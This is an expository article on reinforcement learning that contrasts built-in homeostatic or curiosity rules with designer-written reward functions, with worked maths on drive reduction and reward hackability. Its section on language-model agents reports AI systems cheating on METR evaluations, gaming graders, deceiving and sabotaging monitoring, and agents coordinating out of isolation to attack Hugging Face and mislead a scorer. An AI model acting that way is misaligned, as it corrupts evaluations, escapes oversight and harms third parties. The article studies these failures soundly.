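# Reinforcement from an agent's built-in rules instead of an external reward function

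## Reinforcers, reward functions and built-in rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns what to do by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward signal, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In most applications a person decides in advance what earns a high number, such as winning at chess or finishing a lap without a crash. The agent can instead have fixed, built-in rules, such as "relief of a need is good", and use them to calculate the number in any task. Animals come close to this arrangement. A foraging rat, for example, learns where the food is without anyone assigning it rewards.

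Interest in built-in rules comes largely from a problem with external reward functions. People are bad at writing down what they want as a formula, and a learning algorithm can end up exploiting the difference between the formula and what they want. It is hard to tell whether built-in rules avoid this problem, share it or make it worse, partly because psychologists and computer scientists use the word "reward" for different things.

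### The learning loop

At each time step, a floor-cleaning robot is in some state, which includes its location, its sensor readings and how full its dustbin is. It then takes an action, such as driving forward or switching on the suction. Its policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A reward function assigns a number, called the reward signal, to what just happened. The robot's maker might write a simple reward function that gives one point for every unit of dirt that enters the bin.

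The usual formal statement of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, write it as a list of five things: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

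$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the robot can pick up one unit of dirt in the hallway now, or drive for two steps, collecting nothing, and pick up three units in the kitchen on the third. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the kitchen is worth $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$, which is more than the hallway's 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth only 0.75, so the better policy is to stay in the hallway.

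The robot cannot look up future rewards, so it has to estimate them. The estimate is its value function. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent lands in and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Suppose the robot already values the best action in the kitchen at 3, but still values "drive to the kitchen" at 0. It drives there and receives no reward on the way. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for driving rises from 0 to 0.27, and with repetition it approaches 2.7. So the robot learns to value the drive because of where it leads, even though the drive itself earned no reward.

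### Reinforcers and reward signals

In psychology, a reinforcer is an outcome or internal event that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. A food pellet is the standard example. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz uses "reward" in much this sense, for "objects or events that make us come back for more", and "reward signal" for what certain neurons produce in response. Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote him in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and recommend the same distinction in computing, because researchers there use "reward" for what is really a reward signal, an abstract number whose source makes no difference to the algorithm.

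For the cleaning robot, the arrival of dirt in the bin is the reinforcer, the +1 is the reward signal, and the line of code that turns a sensor reading into +1 is the reward function. A faulty sensor can miss dirt that arrives, so the robot learns nothing from it, or fire on an empty bin, so the robot learns as if it had collected dirt.

Psychologists also distinguish primary reinforcers from secondary ones. In Clark Hull's drive theory, which dominated the subject in the mid-twentieth century, reducing a bodily need is a primary reinforcer, and a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before it becomes a secondary reinforcer. In a learning program, the value function acts as a secondary reinforcer. It is easy to confuse with a built-in rule because both are inside the agent and influence its behaviour. But the agent learns its value function from reward signals, which something else must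 generate. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, therefore count an animal's built-in curiosity as a source of primary reward.

### Inside or outside the agent

Textbooks place the reward function in the agent's environment, which they define as everything the agent cannot change at will. In a cleaning robot, the agent is only the program that makes decisions, so the motors, battery and dirt sensor belong to the environment. The reward computation belongs there too because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite its own task could give itself an easy one. This boundary is a stipulation about the mathematical problem, and it does not prevent a physical robot from gaining access to the chip that stores its score.

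In software, the reward is often literally part of the environment's code. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Its programmers coded the environment to give a reward that grows the longer the pole stays up. Mathewson sees a practical advantage in this, because researchers can compare many agents by the same external measure, which they lose once each agent computes its own reward.

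The standard diagram is misleading for animals, though, because an animal's surroundings don't send it numerical rewards. Barto and Şimşek redrew the diagram for this reason in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In the standard version, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back states and rewards, with the rewards coming from a component called the critic. In their version, the environment has two parts. The external environment is the world outside the animal's body, and it sends only sensations. The internal environment receives these sensations, tracks things like blood sugar, temperature and memories, and contains the critic. It sends states and rewards to the agent, receives the agent's decisions, and turns them into actions on the external world. The agent and the internal environment together make up what we would ordinarily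 call the organism.

Praise and pats on the head fit this scheme because they are stimuli that internal machinery converts into reward signals. The conversion can depend on the condition of the body. Barto and colleagues give the example of food, whose reward depends on how full the animal is. For a robot, reaching the charging dock is the same external event at 15 per cent battery as at 95 per cent, but the critic can assign it quite different rewards.

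Barto and Şimşek conclude that on this model "all reward is intrinsic". They present the new diagram as a more detailed version of the old one, and Singh and colleagues, who adopt it, add that it does not materially change the reinforcement-learning framework. Generating reward inside the machine therefore does not distinguish built-in rules from ordinary reward functions, since the cleaning robot's dirt counter may well be inside the robot too.

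### Problem-specific and problem-independent rewards

Barto and Şimşek propose that the real distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is how widely the reward function applies. Extrinsic reward comes from a problem-specific function, which is meant to make the agent solve one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators. Intrinsic reward comes from a problem-independent function, which is meant to help the agent learn a wide class of problems.

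Mathewson describes a problem-specific reward for the game of Go. The program AlphaGo received zero on every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even this simple reward took some design work, because human players score finished games by different rules and the programmers had to choose a version that a computer could apply. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI used a weighted combination of many signals from the game. Experts on the game chose the weights and later adjusted them a handful of times.

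For the problem-independent kind, Barto and Şimşek built a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent is built to treat changes in light and sound as salient events. In one version, its intrinsic reward for such an event is proportional to its error in predicting it. The first time the agent happens to switch on the light, the surprise brings a large reward, so the agent does it again. With practice its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on to something else. This reward rule does not refer to the monkey, which cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and music is playing. Making it cry out takes a sequence of fourteen steps from a cold start, but far fewer decisions for an agent that has already learned to work the light, the music and the bell.

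A designer can combine intrinsic and external rewards. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the main method as a weighted sum, $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, where $\alpha$ is now a weight, not a learning rate. Barto and Şimşek point out that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and the agent may pursue that reward at the expense of the task. A cleaning robot with too much weight on novelty will leave a dirty kitchen to explore an attic that is already clean. Barto and Şimşek suggest making intrinsic rewards fade with time, or confining them to an early developmental phase.

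It is less clear whether bodily needs are intrinsic or extrinsic, and the literature uses these terms inconsistently. Moerland and colleagues class reward for food as extrinsic because it depends on a resource in the world, even though blood sugar modulates it. They class curiosity as intrinsic because it depends on the agent's own history and can arise anywhere. Aubret and colleagues likewise describe hunger as internal but extrinsic. Hunger is hard to classify under Barto and Şimşek's definition, because it serves no single problem but was hardly designed to aid learning either. Singh and colleagues, including Barto, later abandoned a sharp distinction. They used computer searches to find the reward functions that best serve an outside criterion of fitness, and concluded that rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarding behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

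The term "built-in rule" covers both sides of this dispute. It means any fixed rule inside the agent that turns outcomes into reward signals. Hunger and curiosity both qualify.

### What a built-in rule changes

The cleaning robot's maker could instead delete the line of code that rewards it for collecting dirt and give it three needs: to keep its battery near full, to keep its motor within a safe temperature range, and to have no unseen rooms left on its map. Whenever an action relieves one of these needs, the robot's own software generates a positive reward. Singh and colleagues describe monitoring variables such as power and temperature, and turning any reduction of a drive into reward, as a common way to give a learning agent motives. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) cites an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto that adds up several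 drives, with weights that shift as different needs become more pressing. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the version closest to physiology, as the reduction in the agent's distance from its set points.

A built-in rule is still a reward function in the mathematical sense, because it takes in states and actions and outputs a number. Only the rule about unseen rooms needs an adjustment. The robot earns a reward the first time it enters the kitchen but not the second, although its location and action are the same, so no function of location alone can express the rule. To fix this, the state can include the list of visited rooms, or the reward function can take the whole history as input, which Singh and colleagues allow in general. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change. Barto and colleagues point out that most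 such algorithms work the same way whatever generates the signal, and any theorem about all reward functions also applies to this robot.

The word "policy" can obscure the difference between a built-in rule and learned behaviour. Some descriptions call a built-in rule a "system policy", in the everyday sense of a standing rule, like a shop's refund policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learned way of choosing actions. For a robot that recharges at a dock, "relief of low charge is good" is a built-in rule, while "at 20 per cent battery, turn back to the dock" is part of the policy. The robot will drop that part of the policy if the dock moves or it learns a better habit, but the built-in rule will stay the same.

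The contrast between the two robots, then, has to lie somewhere other than in the mathematics. Five questions bring it out.

| | Robot that earns points for dirt | Robot with needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the computation of the signal happen? | On board or on the maker's server | On board, in the internal environment |
| What does it read? | A dirt sensor | A battery gauge, a thermometer and the robot's own map |
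| How many tasks does it serve? | One | Any task the robot meets |
| Who can change it? | The maker, for each new job | The maker, before the robot starts work |
| Does it state the task? | It tries to | No |

The answers about who can change the signal describe intentions more than facts. In Mathewson's summary of research on agents that evaluate reward internally, a slower evolutionary search constructs the reward function, and the agent cannot modify it during its lifetime. In a real machine, someone has to enforce that restriction, and a reward function stored next to the learning program may be easier for the program to reach than one on a server elsewhere.

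I think whether the signal specifies the task matters most to anyone who hopes to avoid writing a specification. The robot with needs will keep itself charged and cool and inspect every room in the house, but it has no reason to clean. If the maker wants clean floors, one option is a dock that supplies current only after the robot has emptied a full bin into it. Cleaning then becomes a way to recharge. But the maker has now built a specification into the dock's hardware, and the robot can meet it without cleaning by filling its bin from a flowerpot.

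### Four ways for a reward to go wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what its designer wants. For example, the maker of the first robot wants clean floors but rewards it for collecting dirt.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In the classic example, from a footnote in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), an agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up.

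Reward tampering, or wireheading in older writing, means interfering with the reward function or its inputs. The first robot might overwrite its dirt count, and the robot with needs might jam its battery gauge at full.

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. It can happen even if the reward function is exactly right. For example, a cleaning robot trained only in houses where dirt gathers by the doors may learn to seek out doors. In a house where the kitchen is dirty, it will then keep going to the doors.

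## Recorded failures of rewards that designers specify

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to race around the track, but its reward was the game's score, which rose when the boat picked up powerups and did not directly measure progress along the course. The program learned to drive in circles collecting powerups instead of racing.

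*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. It also mentions a robot whose reward came from a trained model instead of a formula. The robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp, so the model wrongly gave it a high score.

Such failures can also appear late in training, so a designer who checks only the early part will miss them. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the designer's reward and performance on the true goal improve together for a while, then performance on the true goal suddenly collapses while the reward keeps rising.

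### Experts writing four numbers

Anecdotes don't reveal how often people get rewards wrong, since few people write up the rewards that worked. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this question in a controlled test. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent on a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

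The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward function was easy to find. It gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants wrote something more elaborate to guide the agent.

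Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and tested it on the real aim. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. Only 14 also passed with food and water in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the experts had written a reward function whose best policy failed at the real aim in at least some layouts.

One participant gave the agent a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks sensible. Food and water can be nine steps apart. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 2.7 walking to the food and about 10 from ten steps of eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The whole trip earns roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps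 earns up to 8.4.

Most participants (83 per cent) talked about ranking states by how good they were, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Anyone who writes a built-in rule can make the same mistake. "Relief of a need is good" sounds right as a judgement of a single moment, but the learning algorithm will sum the rewards for relief over the agent's whole life.

Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward function that participants had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if a function the participant had rejected beat it by a wide margin with any of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One of them rejected a reward function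 that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how well the agents achieved the real aim, and ranked them again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). The results come from one toy task, but built-in rules could have the same problem, because a rule with several needs has weights, and weights that suit one learner may suit another badly.

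### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the first reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

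$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under one reward function but makes things worse under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner will prefer the opposite. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it omits the kitchen but never reverses the owner's ranking of two choices, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

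The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean only the bedroom, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 against 0.9, even though the owner would give the first 1 and the second 1.9.

The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy gets there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further along that direction score higher. If two reward functions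 have different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise the return under one and lower it under the other.

Limiting the policies to those that are nearly optimal, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still leave room for such small changes. But Skalse and colleagues found that in a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

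The main theorem holds for any two reward functions, whoever wrote them, so it covers built-in rules too. Suppose one function rewards clean floors and the other rewards relieving the robot's needs. Unless the two rank every possible policy the same way, some change of policy relieves more need and leaves the floors dirtier. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The rule about unseen rooms meets these assumptions once the state includes the list of visited rooms. A rule that reads a continuous gauge violates the finite-state assumption, but rounding the gauge to whole percentages would fix that.

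A reward can also be a proxy only if there is a true reward for it to stand in for. If nobody wants anything from the robot with needs, it cannot be reward hacking. Once its maker wants clean floors, the theorem applies, even if the maker never wrote that down.

These results don't show how often hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking, and that their definition counts policies no learner would ever find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either built-in rules or designer-specified rewards.

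### When evaluation covers only part of the work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that any optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. They adapt an old result from economics, that employees shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure.

In their model, the quality of a piece of work has $N$ dimensions, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent has a limited budget of effort, and more effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns. The designer gives dimension $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight $r_i$. The agent acts as if its own weights were

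$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The "alignment gap", $\lambda$, is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent would optimize only for what the designer wants, and at 1 only for the evaluation.

Suppose a robot divides its effort between removing dirt, which the evaluation measures, and taking care of the furniture, which it doesn't. The designer gives both a weight of 1, the evaluation gives dirt a weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The robot then acts as if dirt had a weight of 1 and furniture 0.5. If the quality of each task grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the robot spends 80 per cent of its effort on dirt and 20 per cent on the furniture, while the designer would want an even split.

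Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind occurs for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. They say that no alignment researcher could deny their axioms: quality has several dimensions, evaluation is finite, agents respond to evaluation, and effort is limited. But the proof also needs the weights above and the assumption that $\lambda$ is greater than zero. The result depends mainly on that assumption, because an agent with $\lambda = 0$ would divide its effort exactly as the designer wished. The weights also treat the evaluation as a set of separate checks, so the model fits less well when the evaluation is a single test of the finished product, which depends on many dimensions at once.

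When an agent uses many tools, pairs of tools can interact, so the number of possible problems grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, there are about 33 possible problems with 10 tools and 2,575 with 100. A designer who can make three checks per tool covers most of the problems with 10 tools, but only about 12 per cent with 100. Trivial and disastrous interactions count equally in these figures, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean great harm.

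The argument also applies to built-in rules if the rule replaces the evaluation. The robot with needs has no separate concern for what its maker wants. This corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, just outside the range that Wang and Huang consider.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Most recently recorded failures involve language models that write code or operate computers as agents, after reinforcement learning on tasks with automated graders. These agents now cheat often enough to spoil measurements of what they can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. Sol cheated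 more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

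METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Telling a model not to cheat may do little to stop it from hacking its reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR results from June 2025 in which a model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of runs, both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. It did so in 95 per cent of runs when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

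METR's tests were not training, so Sol gained no reward by cheating in them. Rogero attributes the cheating to training, where successful cheating raises the score and the habit is then strengthened. In July 2026 OpenAI described a related pattern called reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Several leading models had reasoned explicitly about their graders at some point in training, without any special prompt.

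Reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a study of models that had learned to hack their rewards. By Rogero's account, these models also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, although this remedy has gaps and researchers don't understand well why it works. It changes the instructions but still rewards cheating, which suggests that the reward function alone does not determine what a model learns.

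The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be kept apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Many agents could already produce the expected answer by other means, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They therefore tried to mislead the scorer, which comes close to reward tampering.

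Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. It is less clear whether more capable models hack rewards more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they hacked less.

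### The missing comparison

All these agents learned at least partly from rewards that people had written or trained for particular tasks. None used a built-in rule instead, so we can't tell from their failures whether such a rule would have done better or worse. The published cases are also a poor guide to how often designer-specified rewards fail, because failures attract attention. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

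In a fair test, the robot that earns points for dirt and the robot with needs would use the same learning algorithm in the same houses, and both would be judged by how clean the floors are. The second robot would also need a reason to clean, such as the dock that charges it only when it delivers a full bin. Any flaw in that arrangement would have to count against the second robot, as a flaw in the dirt counter counts against the first.

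## The mathematics of turning outcomes into reinforcers

To test the robot with needs this way, its designer would first have to turn "relief of a need is good" into a formula. Several formulas fit those words, and under some of them the robot gains reward by running its battery down just to recharge it. Other built-in rules, unrelated to bodily needs, reward an agent for learning about its world or for gaining control over it.

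### Drive reduction

In Hull's 1943 theory, an unmet bodily need produces a drive, an internal pressure to act, and reducing this drive reinforces behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. They describe the body by a list of regulated variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. Write $h_i$ for the need in variable $i$, meaning how far it has fallen below its set point. A need of zero means the variable is where it should be, and a negative need means the body has too much of it. The drive combines all the needs into one number:

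$$D(h) = \Big( \sum_i |h_i|^n \Big)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ set the shape of the function. The reward signal is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

With a single need, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ give $D = h^2$. Suppose a meal lowers an animal's hunger by 0.5.

| Hunger before the meal | Hunger after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
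| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The same meal can be a reinforcer or a punisher, depending on how hungry the animal is. Its reward is $h - 0.25$, where $h$ is the animal's hunger, so the meal reinforces when hunger is above 0.25 and punishes when it is below. At 0.25 the reward is zero, because the meal overshoots the set point by exactly as much as the animal had fallen short of it.

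More generally, the reward for a meal of size $k$ is $k(2h - k)$. At a hunger of 0.8, the reward grows with meal size up to 0.8, then shrinks, and any meal above 1.6 is punishing. Earlier models multiplied the reward for food by the animal's deprivation, so a bigger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin show that this multiplication is a linear approximation to their own rule. In the example, the approximation keeps $2hk$ and drops $k^2$.

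The curve also makes the agent averse to risk. At a hunger of 0.8, a guaranteed meal of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.48, while a 50% chance of a meal of 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.32.

One need can also reduce the reward for relieving another. If the animal has a thirst of 0.8 on top of a hunger of 0.8, the same constants give a drive of about 0.91 before the meal and 0.65 after it. The reward for the meal is therefore 0.26 instead of 0.55, although the meal relieves just as much hunger. This happens because the formula takes a root. If the designer just adds up the squared needs, the reward is 0.55 whether or not the animal is thirsty.

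Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to get all these effects, which they compare with animal behaviour. Other constants produce different behaviour. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that $n = m = 2$ makes the drive the straight-line distance from the set point. With one need, the meal then gives a reward of 0.5 at every level of hunger above 0.5, so a starving animal gets no more reward from it than a fairly hungry one.

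The rule also works in a simulated body. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged agent with eight joints to keep two nutrients in balance by walking to food. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the sum of squared needs, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for the force it used. The experimenters added the penalties to make training easier. Neither penalty follows from a need for nutrients, so the reward combined a built-in rule with a small designer-specified part.

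### A cap on total reward

Rewards for drive reduction largely cancel when the agent adds them up. Over three steps without discounting, the total is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + (D_2 - D_3) = D_0 - D_3$$

Here $D_t$ is short for $D(h_t)$. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. Each drive $D_t$ between the first and the last appears twice, as $-\gamma^{t-1} D_t$ at the end of one step and as $+\gamma^t D_t$ at the start of the next, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1} D_t$. Over $T$ steps the return is therefore

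$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big[ D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1} \big] - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

The return equals the starting drive, $D_0$, minus a discounted penalty for the drive that remains. Since drive is never negative, the return cannot exceed $D_0$. An animal that starts with a hunger of 0.8 can receive a total return of at most 0.64, however many meals it eats.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves this for any policy and any discount factor above 0 and up to 1. Metoyer's agents have three needs that each start at 0.5, so the cap is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. The cap holds even if an agent has an action that resets all its needs to zero, because a reset is also a fall in drive. An agent that never finishes Metoyer's task receives at most 0.75, while the reward for finishing quickly is nearly 1 by itself. But the cap limits only the reward a policy can receive,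 and a learning algorithm may still settle on a poor policy, as it did in Metoyer's experiments.

The cap depends on penalizing the agent when its needs grow. Suppose the robot lets its need for charge rise from 0.3 to 0.8, then brings it back to 0.3. It loses 0.55 as the need grows and regains 0.55 as the need is relieved. If the rule counted only the relief, the robot would gain 0.55 each round and could accumulate unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. Rewarding relief of a need is therefore dangerous unless the rule penalizes growth of the need equally.

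A small bonus is enough to remove the cap. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant $T$ (here a bonus, not a number of steps) to the reward for very tasty food:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}) + T$$

With $T = 0.1$, the meal of 0.5 becomes rewarding at any hunger above 0.15, instead of 0.25, as if the set point had moved. The bonus also never cancels, so an animal collects another 0.1 each time it gets hungry and eats again. Over a long enough life, these bonuses can add up to far more than its starting drive.

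The formula sets no comparable lower limit. If an agent's needs can only grow from now on, every future reward is zero or negative, and the agent does better by ending the episode. A designer who wants the agent to survive has to penalize death, for example by treating it as a very large need.

### Why the discount factor matters

Suppose an animal with a hunger of 0.8 can eat the meal now or one step later, and its hunger doesn't grow while it waits. Eating now gives a reward of 0.55. Waiting gives 0 and then 0.55, which comes to $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$ with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying hungry for one more step therefore lowers the discounted reward by 0.055.

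With a discount factor of 1, both choices earn 0.55, and so does waiting a thousand steps. The cost term in the return is multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, so it becomes zero and only the first and last states affect the return. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent has to discount the future to keep its body stable. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer a short route to the set point over one that takes it close to death.

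Their simulations show that learning can still make an agent somewhat cautious. An agent that knew nothing about its body started 30 units from the set point and moved its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never got more than 40 units from the set point. It tended to turn back before going far, and it learned from the punishment for each step in the wrong direction. According to Keramati and Gutkin, agents also stayed within some limit without discounting.

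### Seeking reward and seeking stability

Keramati and Gutkin's main result follows directly from the return formula. For all paths through the space of needs that start at the same point and end at the set point, the starting drive is the same and the last drive, $D_T$, is zero, so their returns can differ only through the discounted sum of drives. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the path with the most discounted reward is therefore also the path with the smallest discounted sum of drives, and in this sense seeking reward is equivalent to seeking stability.

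An old objection to Hull is that some animals warm themselves before the cold arrives, which moves them away from their set point and so increases their drive. An agent that adds up future rewards can learn to do this. Suppose an animal is at its ideal temperature and a signal warns that the next step will cool it by 0.6. If it does nothing, its drive will rise from 0 to 0.36, a discounted penalty of $0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.324$. If it first warms itself by 0.3, it incurs an immediate penalty of only 0.09. The cold then takes it from 0.3 too warm to 0.3 too cold, which leaves its drive unchanged and adds no further penalty. The value function also solves another of Hull's problems, because a light that predicts food can gain value without relieving any hunger.

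The equivalence requires the path to end at the set point, a condition that is easy to miss because it appears only in the proof. Suppose two animals start with a hunger of 0.8 and live for two steps. The first eats at once, then gets slightly hungrier and ends at 0.4. The second stays at 0.8 for a step, then eats and ends at 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first receives a total discounted reward of 0.487 and the second receives 0.495, although the discounted sum of drives is 0.234 for the first and 0.721 for the second. The second animal is hungry for longer but receives more reward because the drive at the final state counts in full, while the drive at every earlier state is multiplied by 0.1. This matters for any agent trained in short episodes. If the agent lives forever and its drive is bounded, the final term shrinks to zero and the equivalence holds again.

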